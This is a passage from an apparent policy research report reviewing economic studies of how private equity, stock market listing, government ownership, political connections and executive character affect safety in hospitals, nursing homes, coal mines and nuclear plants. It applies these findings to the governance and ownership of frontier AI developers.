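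Two large studies found no rise in deaths. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with five serious conditions at 257 purchased hospitals and more than 3,000 others. After a purchase, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.4 percentage points more than at the other hospitals. The study found no such difference for stroke, heart failure, lung disease or pneumonia. But over half of the purchased hospitals belonged to one chain, HCA, and the estimated improvement at the rest was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

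Gao, Kim and Sevilir, in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, also found no increase in deaths or readmissions. The hospitals cut medical staff only temporarily, while cuts to administrative staff lasted. Patients became less satisfied. According to ESMT Berlin's *When private equity buys hospitals*, the study compared these hospitals with hospitals that had other kinds of buyer and with hospitals that nobody bought, over as long as eight years.

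These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most falls and infections are not fatal, so preventable harm can rise by a quarter without a visible change in deaths. Studies of admitted patients also miss people who die in the emergency department before admission. The harm does not extend to every part of medicine. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in how many patients were hospitalized after funds bought primary care practices.

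### Hospitals that gave up nonprofit status

A hospital can also change from nonprofit to for-profit without a private equity buyout, which is closer to OpenAI's conversion. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) studied hospital ownership changes in both directions between 1984 and 1995. Deaths among elderly patients rose for at least two years after a hospital became for-profit, and then the effect faded. They stressed that outsiders would find such a rise hard to detect.

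A larger study of more recent conversions found no such effect. It compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit in the 2000s with 631 that did not, according to Healthcare Dive. Profit margins grew by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the others, according to Healio (2014). Scores for following recommended treatment improved almost equally in both groups, and death rates did not diverge. Ashish Jha, the senior author, called the focus on legal status "a distraction" in Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

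The result may depend on which outcomes researchers measure. Sloan, in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, found no change in deaths inside converted hospitals but more complications among pneumonia patients. Sloan also cited other research in which more patients died after going home. The evidence that giving up nonprofit status harms patients is weaker than the evidence about private equity in nursing homes. One reason could be that a conversion alone doesn't load a hospital with debt or give its managers a deadline for selling it.

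### Cleaner restaurants and safer workplaces

Private equity ownership does not always make businesses more careless. Bernstein and Sheen (2016), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, studied health inspections of more than 50,000 restaurants in Florida, where funds bought 101 chains between 2002 and 2012. They found that hygiene improved after a purchase, especially on the violations most dangerous to customers, and that the gains grew over five years.

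The study had an unusually good comparison group because many chains own some of their restaurants and license others to independent operators, who use the same name and menu. A fund that buys the chain has little control over the licensed restaurants. The improvement was larger in the restaurants the chain owned, so a general change in the brand or its customers cannot explain all of it. The funds were saving money at the same time. Bernstein and Sheen also found slightly fewer staff and lower menu prices.

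Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, also found a lasting fall in injury rates and fewer violations of safety law after funds bought listed US companies. Injury rates fell by between 11% and 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. The companies cut jobs mainly at sites with few injuries, so the fall did not come simply from closing their most dangerous operations. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from the stock market's pressure for quick results.

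Buyouts affect more than employees' safety at work. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* followed 56,000 Dutch workers and found no damage to their health, but the workers lost jobs and income, and those in poor health lost far more.

### Which care profit-seeking owners cut

One explanation that could reconcile most of these results is that profit-seeking owners may cut care that customers and payers cannot see, and improve care that brings in money before they sell. Restaurants depend on repeat customers, and inspectors visit their kitchens. An injury at work can stop production and lead to a lawsuit. In both cases, carelessness soon costs the owner money. Nursing home patients, by contrast, are often frail or confused, the government pays most of the bill, and few families can tell whether a death was avoidable.

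Some details of the nursing home study support this account. Purchased homes added the nurses whom regulators count and cut the ones who mostly provide comfort and attention. They also kept patients longer when it paid. Medicare covers the full cost of only the first 20 days, and purchased homes became more likely to keep patients beyond 15 days but hardly more likely to keep them beyond 35. Experienced funds had the strongest effects in both industries, making restaurants cleaner and nursing homes worse, apparently because expertise made owners better at whatever was profitable.

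*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) covers German hospitals acquired by any type of buyer. After acquisition, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points. More of the hospitals also gained a laboratory for opening blocked arteries, which a new owner with money can buy quickly. The death rate for stroke, which needs more coordination between staff, did not fall significantly.

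But tracking the quality of care did not always protect it. Medicare tracks falls and infections in hospitals and cuts payments to the worst performers, yet these harms rose under private equity ownership. Nursing homes' public ratings also fell. Tracking restrains an owner only if a bad result costs more than the precaution, and Medicare's penalties may have been smaller than the savings on salaries. Earlier research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that families barely respond to nursing home ratings.

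The part of the explanation about owners' short time horizons has less support. Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference in the depth of cuts between older and newer funds, even though older funds have less time left to repay their investors. Restaurants kept improving for years, and injuries fell most at companies that were more likely to later go public. An owner who plans to sell can profit from safety if the buyer can observe it.

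Business customers will notice if an AI model deletes their files or leaks their data, and can move to a competitor, so a profit-seeking owner has reason to test for such faults. It is harder for outsiders to judge tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would escape its developer's control. They can count the tests in a published report but can't easily tell whether anyone followed up a strange result. The victims of a failure might also not be customers, which would make them more like people living near private-equity-backed polluters than like restaurant guests. An owner looking for savings might therefore keep publishing the report but cut the staff time behind it, much as the nursing homes kept their registered nurses but cut back on nursing assistants.

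There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect at AI developers. First, an elderly patient's death seldom makes the news, whereas an AI company's owners would lose customers, and perhaps their investment, if investigators could trace a serious accident to the company. Second, no private equity fund owns any of the best-known frontier developers. The nursing homes with the largest liabilities made the deepest cuts, so their experience is most relevant to a developer that owes large fixed payments, whoever owns it.

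## Coal mines and factories owned by private and listed companies

Frontier AI developers are more likely to list on a stock exchange than to sell themselves to a private equity fund. A listing usually replaces a few large owners with thousands of small ones, who can sell at any time and often judge the company by its quarterly profits. The most detailed evidence on whether listing makes a company less careful comes from US coal mines, which often pass between private and listed owners.

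On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Over the previous two years, the mine's output per working hour had risen sharply. Inspectors had recorded nearly 1,700 safety violations and issued fines of just over $3 million, or roughly $1,800 per violation. Independent investigators concluded that Massey Energy, the listed company that owned the mine, "placed the drive to produce above worker safety". Private owners run dangerous mines too, so one disaster cannot show that being listed on the stock market made the mine more dangerous. Chen and Wittry, who cite this case, therefore compared thousands of mines.

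### Mines before and after a listing

The study covers 5,332 mines, with output figures from 1983 to 2022 and safety violations from 1994 onward. A mine went from private to listed ownership when its owner held an IPO or when a listed company bought it, and some mines went the other way. Chen and Wittry compared each mine before and after such a change. They adjusted for anything that affected all the mines in a county in the same year, such as a change in the local coal price. The law requires at least four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, so recorded violations depend less on where inspectors choose to go than they do in most industries.

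After mines moved from private to listed owners, their output per working hour rose by about 11% and their safety violations by 33%. Violations that inspectors thought likely to cause an accident rose by 45%, and the rest by 29%. The serious violations matter most because only they were clearly associated with fatal accidents. Injuries rose by about 23%. Estimated deaths also rose, but by too little to rule out chance.

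Violations per ton of coal also rose, so the increase in violations does not seem to come only from digging more coal. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm the per-ton rise for surface or underground mines separately. Safety work takes time away from production, because miners cannot dig in a tunnel while a crew is reinforcing its roof. A typical mine runs three production shifts for every maintenance shift. To produce 11% more coal without extra workers or machines, it would have to switch between a quarter and a third of its maintenance shifts to production.

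Both increases began in the year the mine changed owners and lasted for at least five years. If listed companies had bought mines that were already getting worse, violations should have started rising earlier. The results for mines that went from listed to private owners are similar but weaker. Serious violations fell by about a third, but the fall in total violations could be due to chance.

### Why scattered shareholders might pay for output

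In the 16 IPOs with clear figures, the controlling shareholder's average stake fell from 60% to just over 30%. A shareholder who owns 60% of a mining company has more reason to question its managers closely than one who owns 0.1% and would rather leave that to others. Chen and Wittry argue that owners who find it too burdensome to watch managers pay them for results instead.

In their model, the owners can see how much coal a mine produces but not how it was produced. In a good year, a manager who works carefully gets high output, but in a bad year the same care gets only moderate output. A manager who skips maintenance can get high output in both. On average, skipping maintenance therefore raises the manager's pay by

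p × η × (W_high − W_low)

Here p is the chance that the mine produces anything, η is the chance of a bad year, and W_high and W_low are the bonuses for high and moderate output. If p is 0.9, η is 0.3, and the bonuses are $1 million and $200,000, skipping maintenance is worth $216,000 a year to the manager, but it would be worth nothing if the two bonuses were the same.

Owners could remove the temptation by paying equal bonuses, but rewarding only high output is the cheapest way to motivate managers, because high output is the best sign that they have worked hard. Owners also get more coal this way and pay for only part of the harm. When monitoring is cheap, they prefer to monitor managers and pay equal bonuses. Above a certain monitoring cost, they monitor less and pay a bonus only for high output. Larger fines raise that threshold. In the shortcut condition, a bonus only for high output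 raises *s*, the share of the saving that the decision-maker keeps, without making them pay for more of the harm.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because private companies rarely publish what they pay their managers. Serious violations clearly increased only at newly listed companies that paid their chief executive a bonus. But 87% of the records in that test came from such companies, so the comparison group was small. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose directors and executives owned less than 25% of the shares after the IPO.

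*Is Public Equity Deadly?*, an earlier study by Gilje and Wittry, also found that safety deteriorated under listed owners, but it points to private owners' ties with local communities as part of the explanation. An owner who knows the miners' families may give more weight to their safety, which means a higher *a* in the shortcut condition. That concern could disappear when strangers buy the company, even if bonuses stay the same.

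The implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. Any developer that rewards managers for launches or revenue could tempt them in the same way as bonuses at a coal company. Local ties are less relevant, because an AI developer's private owners have no particular connection to most of the people an accident would harm.

### What limited the rise in violations

Some newly listed companies had much smaller increases than others. The table converts Chen and Wittry's estimates into percentages. Its first row covers only serious violations, and the other rows cover all violations.

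| Condition | Rise in violations without it | Rise with it |
|---|---|---|
| Committed institutional investors | 83% | 3% |
| At least half of the board is independent | 58% | 27% |
| Share price that reveals a lot about the company | 67% | 5% |
| Miners belong to the main coal union | 40% | 21% |
| High debt at the time of listing | 59% | 17% |

The committed investors were institutions that tend to hold large stakes for years. They usually owned only a few percent of these companies, but the rise in serious violations almost disappeared where they had invested. The total share held by institutions made no such difference, so it seems to matter which institutions invest. Strict enforcement also helped. Listed mines had about 12% fewer violations for each extra non-routine inspection that other mines in the district had received, on average, the year before.

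Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with debt and cash shortages, and fall when more cash comes in. This suggests that listing can also improve safety by bringing in cash. For a company that can barely pay for maintenance, new money from shareholders may offset part of the harm from weaker monitoring.

Apart from those for unions and inspections, these comparisons rest on at most 34 companies that went public during the study. Companies also choose their own boards, and a careful company may be more likely to appoint independent directors. The table therefore shows where the increase was smaller, but it doesn't test what would happen if a careless company changed its board.

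### Two funds that had to sell their coal shares

An IPO changes many things at once, so Chen and Wittry looked for a case in which monitoring weakened for an unrelated reason. In 2015, governments ordered two large public funds, Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalPERS (the pension fund for California's public employees), to sell shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. Both funds could keep shares in producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. The orders were meant to fight climate change and had nothing to do with mine safety, and thermal coal producers had not been more dangerous than metallurgical coal producers.

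From 2015, violations at listed coal companies rose by about half relative to those at private companies. The increase occurred only at listed producers of thermal coal, not at listed producers of metallurgical coal. The profit targets for managers' bonuses also rose by more than half at the listed thermal producers. This fits the proposed mechanism, though the data on targets cover only 22 companies. Signs of aggressive accounting also increased, which suggests that managers were under less supervision in general.

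The two funds alone seem unlikely to have made such a large difference. Together they held only about 1% of the average listed coal company, although Chen and Wittry think their data understate these holdings. The funds may have had more influence than their votes suggest, since both have long campaigned on boards and executive pay. Other committed investors also left thermal coal around the same time, so the test may reflect a wider retreat. It could also reflect anything else that hit listed thermal producers in particular, such as a fall in their share prices that pushed managers to cut costs.

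CalPERS had opposed the order, arguing that talking to companies works better than selling their shares. The coal evidence gives this view some support, and it is a warning to investors who refuse on principle to own part of an AI developer. Selling listed shares takes no money from the company, because someone else buys them, and the new owner may monitor managers less. But the warning applies only to investors who would have used their influence. An investor with non-voting shares, or one a founder can always outvote, gives up little influence by selling. By contrast, refusing to buy new shares from a developer that needs cash could slow the company down if no other investor steps in.

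### Injuries and pollution in other industries

Listed companies are not more dangerous in every industry. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. Even before any adjustment, the average injury rate was 8.4 at listed companies and 9.1 at private ones, according to the appendix to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*

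The likely reason is that listed companies face more scrutiny. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* reports that newspapers pay more attention to their safety problems, and that regulators give them more non-routine inspections and larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

This may explain why coal mines are different. Chen and Wittry found that regulators watched listed and private mines about equally, so a listing increased the pressure to produce without adding scrutiny. In other industries, a listing may increase both. However, Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell after private equity funds bought listed companies, which suggests that leaving the stock market can make workplaces safer, at least under that type of owner.

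A stock market listing may also add less scrutiny for an AI developer than for an ordinary company. Journalists already follow the best-known developers closely, listed or not, and no regulator inspects them as regularly as coal mines are inspected. A listing would mainly require them to disclose more about their finances and business risks.

Pollution is a useful comparison because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Shive and Forster used US government data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without a private equity owner emitted about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary) less than comparable listed companies. In the study's broader dataset, this difference equals about 33% lower emissions for a typical company.

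The gap appears only after adjusting for differences such as industry, location and size. Without those adjustments, the independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue. Electric utilities allow a more direct comparison, because their emissions can be measured per unit of electricity generated. Among utilities, the gap was roughly a fifth, and adjusting for the age of the generators removed about half of it.

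Independent private companies also received fewer environmental penalties. But when Shive and Forster matched each private company with a similar listed one, the difference was clear only for the most serious cases, those that went to court.

These results provide little evidence about companies that founders control. The most common type of private energy company in the study is a cooperative owned by its customers, who share profits according to how much energy they use. Such owners may care about pollution for reasons that don't apply to the founder of a technology company.

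Shive and Forster found that among listed companies, emissions were about 10% lower where mutual funds held 10 percentage points more of the shares. It is unclear which funds account for this, because actively managed funds seemed to matter in one version of the analysis and index funds in another. Emissions were also lower at companies with larger boards, but were not linked to whether the chief executive also chaired the board. These results only partly support the theory of amoral drift, in which scattered owners feel less responsible for harm.

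### Profit forecasts and activist funds

Listed companies also face pressure to meet the profits that stock market analysts forecast. eBay's share price dropped 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 fell one cent per share short of the forecast. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether this pressure leads to employee injuries. They looked at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, because those companies are the most likely to have strained to do so.

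Such companies had an injury rate about 12% higher than others, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%, using injury data from 2002 to 2011. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone, which may include training and supervision. This doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, since a company in trouble might overwork its staff anyway.

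The link was weaker in highly unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. It was also weaker at companies with large government contracts, because governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. A government that buys AI models could likewise restrict bids from careless developers, if it can identify them.

Chen and Wittry give a different explanation of why listing leads to harm. If managers neglect safety to meet a quarterly target and later shareholders bear the losses from lawsuits and lost production, patient owners would be a remedy. But if the company never pays for most of the harm, even an owner who plans to hold the shares for thirty years gains from neglecting safety, and only larger penalties or more concern for others would help. Thermal coal producers did not become more likely to narrowly meet their profit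 forecasts after the two funds left, which supports the second explanation. Both problems could exist at an AI developer, so protecting founders from impatient shareholders would solve at most one of them.

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and campaign to change how it is run. Their close monitoring of managers does not always make companies safer. *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* found that injuries and illnesses increased at companies that activist institutions had targeted. *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), a doctoral thesis, found the same increase at companies targeted by activist hedge funds, and found that these companies cut safety-related investment.

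By contrast, Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, found that chemical emissions fell by 17% at the plants of companies that hedge funds had targeted. Most of the fall seems to have come from lower production, although emissions per unit of output also fell by 8%. An investor who wants a company to spend less may therefore reduce one kind of harm and increase another.

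The same could happen at an AI developer. An activist who demands lower costs might slow the race by cutting spending on computing power, or might weaken safety by cutting the staff who test models. INSEAD Knowledge's *Shareholder Activism at What Price?* reports that the hedge fund TCI publicly urged Google to reduce its workforce two months before Google announced 12,000 layoffs, though the timing alone does not show that the fund caused them. Such funds may differ from the committed investors in coal in what they ask for, since CalPERS and Norway's fund concentrated on how companies supervise and pay their managers.

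### How far the results apply to AI developers

Mine accidents are visible, and employers and workers bear most of their cost. Chen and Wittry cite estimates that society as a whole bears about 20% of the direct costs of dangerous workplaces. Its share could be far larger after a severe AI accident. AI developers also lack the inspectors and strong safety unions that limited the rise in violations in mining. Weak monitoring could therefore do more damage at an AI developer than at a mine.

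However, a coal producer cannot charge more for coal from a safe mine, whereas an AI developer can win customers with a reliable model. Ownership of AI developers is also often dispersed long before they list. For example, none of Anthropic's founders held a large stake before its IPO, so the listing could not disperse ownership as much as when a coal company's main shareholder's stake fell from 60% to 30%.

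## Nuclear reactors sold to private operators, and plants owned by governments

Coal mines have so many accidents that researchers can compare owners by their accident counts. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power, where severe accidents are rare but can do more damage than the owner can pay for. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan caused $166 billion of damage in about four years, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015). Around the year 2000, about half of the commercial reactors in the United States changed owners, which let economists test whether a stronger profit motive makes operators careless.

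### Reactors before and after a sale

Before the sales, utilities ran the reactors, and regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' costs plus a return. The buyers were independent power producers, which sell electricity at the market price and keep what they earn, so they gained more than the utilities had from each extra hour of output. Most of the utilities already had private shareholders, so the sales were generally not a change from public to private ownership.

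*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences to compare reactors sold to private operators with those that utilities kept. Hausman's summary (2014) lists four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. The comparison adjusts for nationwide trends and for the reactors' size and technology. All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others.

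The sold reactors also generated over 40 billion more kilowatt-hours a year, according to Davis and Wolfram, whom Hausman cites. *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data. A reactor that runs longer has more chances to malfunction, so even an unchanged safety record would have been a good result.

However, Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai re-examined the initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which they could not distinguish from zero when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side reports that the sales made reactors less safe, but it is doubtful that the sales made reactors much safer.

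### Why profit did not make operators careless

A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it stops. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns nearly $1 million a day, so a three-week shutdown costs about $20 million. A $2 million repair that removes a 15% chance of such a shutdown saves $3 million on average, so the owner should pay for it. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to make the repair. In the shortcut condition, selling at market prices raises *b*, the share of the harm that the decision-maker bears.

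Skipping maintenance lets a mine produce more coal, at least until an accident, but at a reactor it is more likely to stop production. This may explain why coal mines, unlike reactors, became more dangerous as their output rose.

The argument holds only if unsafe reactors stop running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at each plant and can order a shutdown. Without this oversight, an owner could keep running a reactor with a fault that endangered the public but didn't interrupt production. Hausman warns that the results might not hold under a weaker regulator. Strict review before a plant opens may also help. Benson (2022), in *Uranium Triangle*, found fewer reportable safety events at reactors whose licence reviews had taken longer.

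The industry also polices its own members. After a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. This is in their own interest because an accident at one company's reactor could lead to costly new rules for all of them. They also share part of the cost of an accident, because US law adds a layer of industry-wide insurance to the cover that each owner buys. In *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), Dubin and Rothwell argued that owners of riskier reactors should pay more into such a scheme, because equal payments give them too little reason to improve.

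Hausman's comparison shows what happened when the profit motive became stronger in an industry that already had inspectors and the institute. Both covered sold and unsold reactors alike, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed to safety.

AI developers also lose revenue when their service goes down, but a model that could help someone build a weapon can keep running and earning money. The owner loses money from that flaw only if a regulator, an insurer or a major customer can force the model off the market. Hausman adds that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. A developer running out of money could be in the same position.

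### Accidents too rare to count

None of Hausman's four measures counts meltdowns. The research assumes that a reactor with fewer small problems is also less likely to have a disaster. That is plausible for disasters that start with faulty equipment or a mistake in the control room, but less so for Fukushima, where a tsunami destroyed the plant. A reactor behind a sea wall that is too low can run smoothly for decades and look like one of the safest in the country on these measures. In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, Ramseyer points out that massive earthquakes and tsunamis strike the Fukushima coast every century, and argues that Tokyo Electric built its reactors as it did because limited liability meant it would never pay the full cost of a meltdown.

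Comparing private and government operators by counting disasters would take far too long. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimates that 388 reactors have a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. If the risk is constant, that averages one accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, so 50 reactors would average one every 700 to 1,700 years.

If selling those fifty reactors tripled the risk of such an accident, the chance of getting through ten years without one would fall only from 98.5% to 95.6%, even with the higher estimate of the risk. A decade without a disaster would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the new owners were more careless. Small accidents can also be a misleading guide to total harm, because nuclear accidents have become less frequent but more severe.

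Another difficulty is that the number of recorded safety events can change while the danger stays the same, if a new owner changes how openly a plant reports its problems. Bizet (2017) studied French nuclear plants and found that local monitoring made managers report more events but did not make them run the plants more carefully.

Both difficulties apply to AI developers. A developer that reports few incidents may be careful, or it may not be looking for them. And a long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about how its owners affect safety if the yearly risk was low anyway.

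### Violations at publicly owned plants

A government might be a safer owner than a private company because it answers to many of the people an accident would harm. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tested a more pessimistic view of government ownership by comparing how often public and private facilities in the United States broke environmental law.

The study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. It also covers 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for state, year, past violations and local conditions such as poverty. The table gives the differences they found.

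| Type of violation | Typical level, all owners | Difference at public facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 11% of facilities a year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach, usually of pollution limits | 5% of facilities a year | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated drinking water | 0.15 violations a year | 14% more |
| Failure to test water or report results properly | 0.69 violations a year | 29% more |

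Testing and reporting failures may be the best evidence of how ownership affects safety, because a missed test is usually the utility's own fault, while contaminated water can come from a polluted river that no manager controls.

Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. A public power plant or hospital that broke the air pollution law was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. The differences in sanctions of any kind, and in formal action against water utilities, were small and could be due to chance.

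Konisky and Teodoro attribute this pattern to politics. A private water company can often recover the cost of a new treatment system through its prices, but the manager of a city utility has to persuade politicians to raise bills or spend tax money. A fine hurts a public agency less because the public pays it, and the regulator can hardly close the city's only water supply. Public agencies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court cases over a dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

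This evidence is weaker than evidence from facilities that changed owners would be. Governments may own the facilities that are hardest to run, such as hospitals that must take every patient, and the analysis does not adjust for the age or fuel of power plants. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that public and private water systems differ little in compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly match theirs. The findings give little reason to expect a public owner to be more careful, but they don't prove that public ownership causes violations.

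### Worker deaths at politically connected companies

Governments can also protect companies they don't own. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013 and counted a company as connected if any of its top executives had held a high-level government post.

Politically connected companies in China had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. At those rates, a connected company with 10,000 workers would have a death about every 14 months, and an unconnected one about every four years. In more careful comparisons, the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones. The pattern also appeared within individual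 companies as connected executives came and went.

The likely reason is that connections kept inspectors away. Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected company, while the rate at comparable unconnected companies was just under 5%. This protection seems to have ended once workers died. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell by up to 9% relative to those of unconnected companies. Over the following year, their extra profits disappeared and they became less likely to employ connected executives.

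Some provinces began to promote officials only if their region met its safety target. Death rates then fell, mainly at politically connected companies, which suggests that officials who had tolerated dangerous companies began to enforce the law. But neither the connections nor the new rules were assigned at random. Companies might hire former officials because they are already in trouble with regulators, and Fisman and Wang present the results with some caution.

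Adjusting for state ownership did not change the study's results, so the danger seems to come from companies' connections to officials. This makes the study relevant to AI, because the best-known developers, including DeepSeek in China, are private companies that could still gain from such connections.

### Proposals for governments to own part of AI developers

In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and notes that Anthropic was not taking part. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman had suggested that other leading developers do the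 same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger transfer. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies and put the shares in a fund worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public. The first annual dividend would be about $1,000 per person (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

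These plans are mainly about sharing the wealth from AI, but they could affect safety. In the earlier example, skipping $100 million of tests added $500 million of expected harm. A government that owned 5% of the developer would gain $5 million from skipping them, and one that owned 50% would gain $50 million. If half the harm fell on its own citizens, a government that fully counted their losses would want the tests in either case. It would also want them if it owned no shares, and it could require them by law.

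The best safety argument for a government stake is therefore that it can bring control and information. A commission with a veto could stop a release that no existing law forbids, and state-appointed directors could see test results that outsiders don't. A government with equal stakes in every American developer, like a fund that owns the whole market, would also have less reason to encourage a race at home, though it might still urge them all to beat Chinese companies. A 5% stake without votes or access to information would bring few of these advantages.

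The main danger is that the government gains an interest in the developer's success. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan gives the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. A developer that expected a rescue would have less to fear from an accident. The conflict of interest would be small with a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $43 billion at the valuation given earlier. It could be severe with a $7 trillion fund, about as much as the federal government spends in a year. If a pause in releases lowered the fund's value by a tenth, the loss would be $700 billion, and voters' dividends could shrink.

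The design of a stake could limit this danger. China's former coal ministry had to both increase output and protect miners, and in 2001 the central government created a separate safety agency to divide those tasks. Similarly, an American fund could have no say over the officials who regulate AI, and those officials' careers could depend on safety, as in the Chinese provinces. Under the Sanders bill, however, one commission would both manage the shares and judge whether a company's decisions hurt the public.

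A government could instead pay for a public AI developer or for safety work at private ones. Public money can cover tests that investors would never fund, and a public developer has no shareholders expecting a return. Its managers would still have to ask politicians for money, a difficulty Konisky and Teodoro describe at city water utilities. A separate safety budget would help only if someone checked how the developer spent it. China already makes companies in dangerous industries set money aside for safety, and the coal companies in Fisman and Wang's study set aside an average of just over 1% of revenue. Weak local enforcement has nevertheless kept the country's safety record poor.

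## Executives whose character or pay predicts misconduct

Executives make most of the decisions about precautions, whoever owns the company. In the shortcut condition, their character mainly affects *a*, the weight they give to harm to others, and their pay largely determines *s*, the share of a saving that they keep. If *a* varies widely from person to person, an AI developer's safety could depend more on who runs it than on who owns it. Owners would still matter because they, or the directors they elect, hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive.

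### Private conduct and fraud

*Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2014) used background checks on chief executives and finance chiefs to test whether behaviour outside work predicts false accounts. Executives with a legal record, for anything from a traffic offence to domestic violence, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Their records did not predict fraud by colleagues or unintentional errors in the accounts.

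By contrast, chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves. But fraud by other insiders and unintentional errors were more common at their companies, and the difference grew the longer they stayed. There was also some evidence that they appointed finance chiefs with similar tastes, and that share-based pay rose and boards became less watchful during their tenure. An executive's character may therefore affect a company partly by changing how it pays and supervises other people.

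Background checks are expensive, so the samples were small. Misreporting companies made up a far larger share of the samples than of companies overall, so the study can show that legal records are more common among executives who commit fraud, but not how often an executive with a record goes on to commit it. It also covers only misreporting that the authorities detected.

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, used a larger source of data, the 36 million accounts exposed by hackers in 2015 at Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people seeking affairs. They matched the names and billing addresses of paying users to professionals with a record of misconduct, and to similar professionals without one.

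| People with a record of misconduct | Number | Paying users | Paying users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in civil fraud cases brought by the US stock market regulator | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The difference for the fraud defendants is less certain than the other two. A further test covered 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 finance chiefs of listed US companies. In an average year, 5.6% of the companies faced a shareholder class action or had misstated their accounts. The risk was about double, or 5.6 percentage points higher, at companies whose chief executive or finance chief was a paying user. Only 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs were paying users, so the estimate is rough, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9 points.

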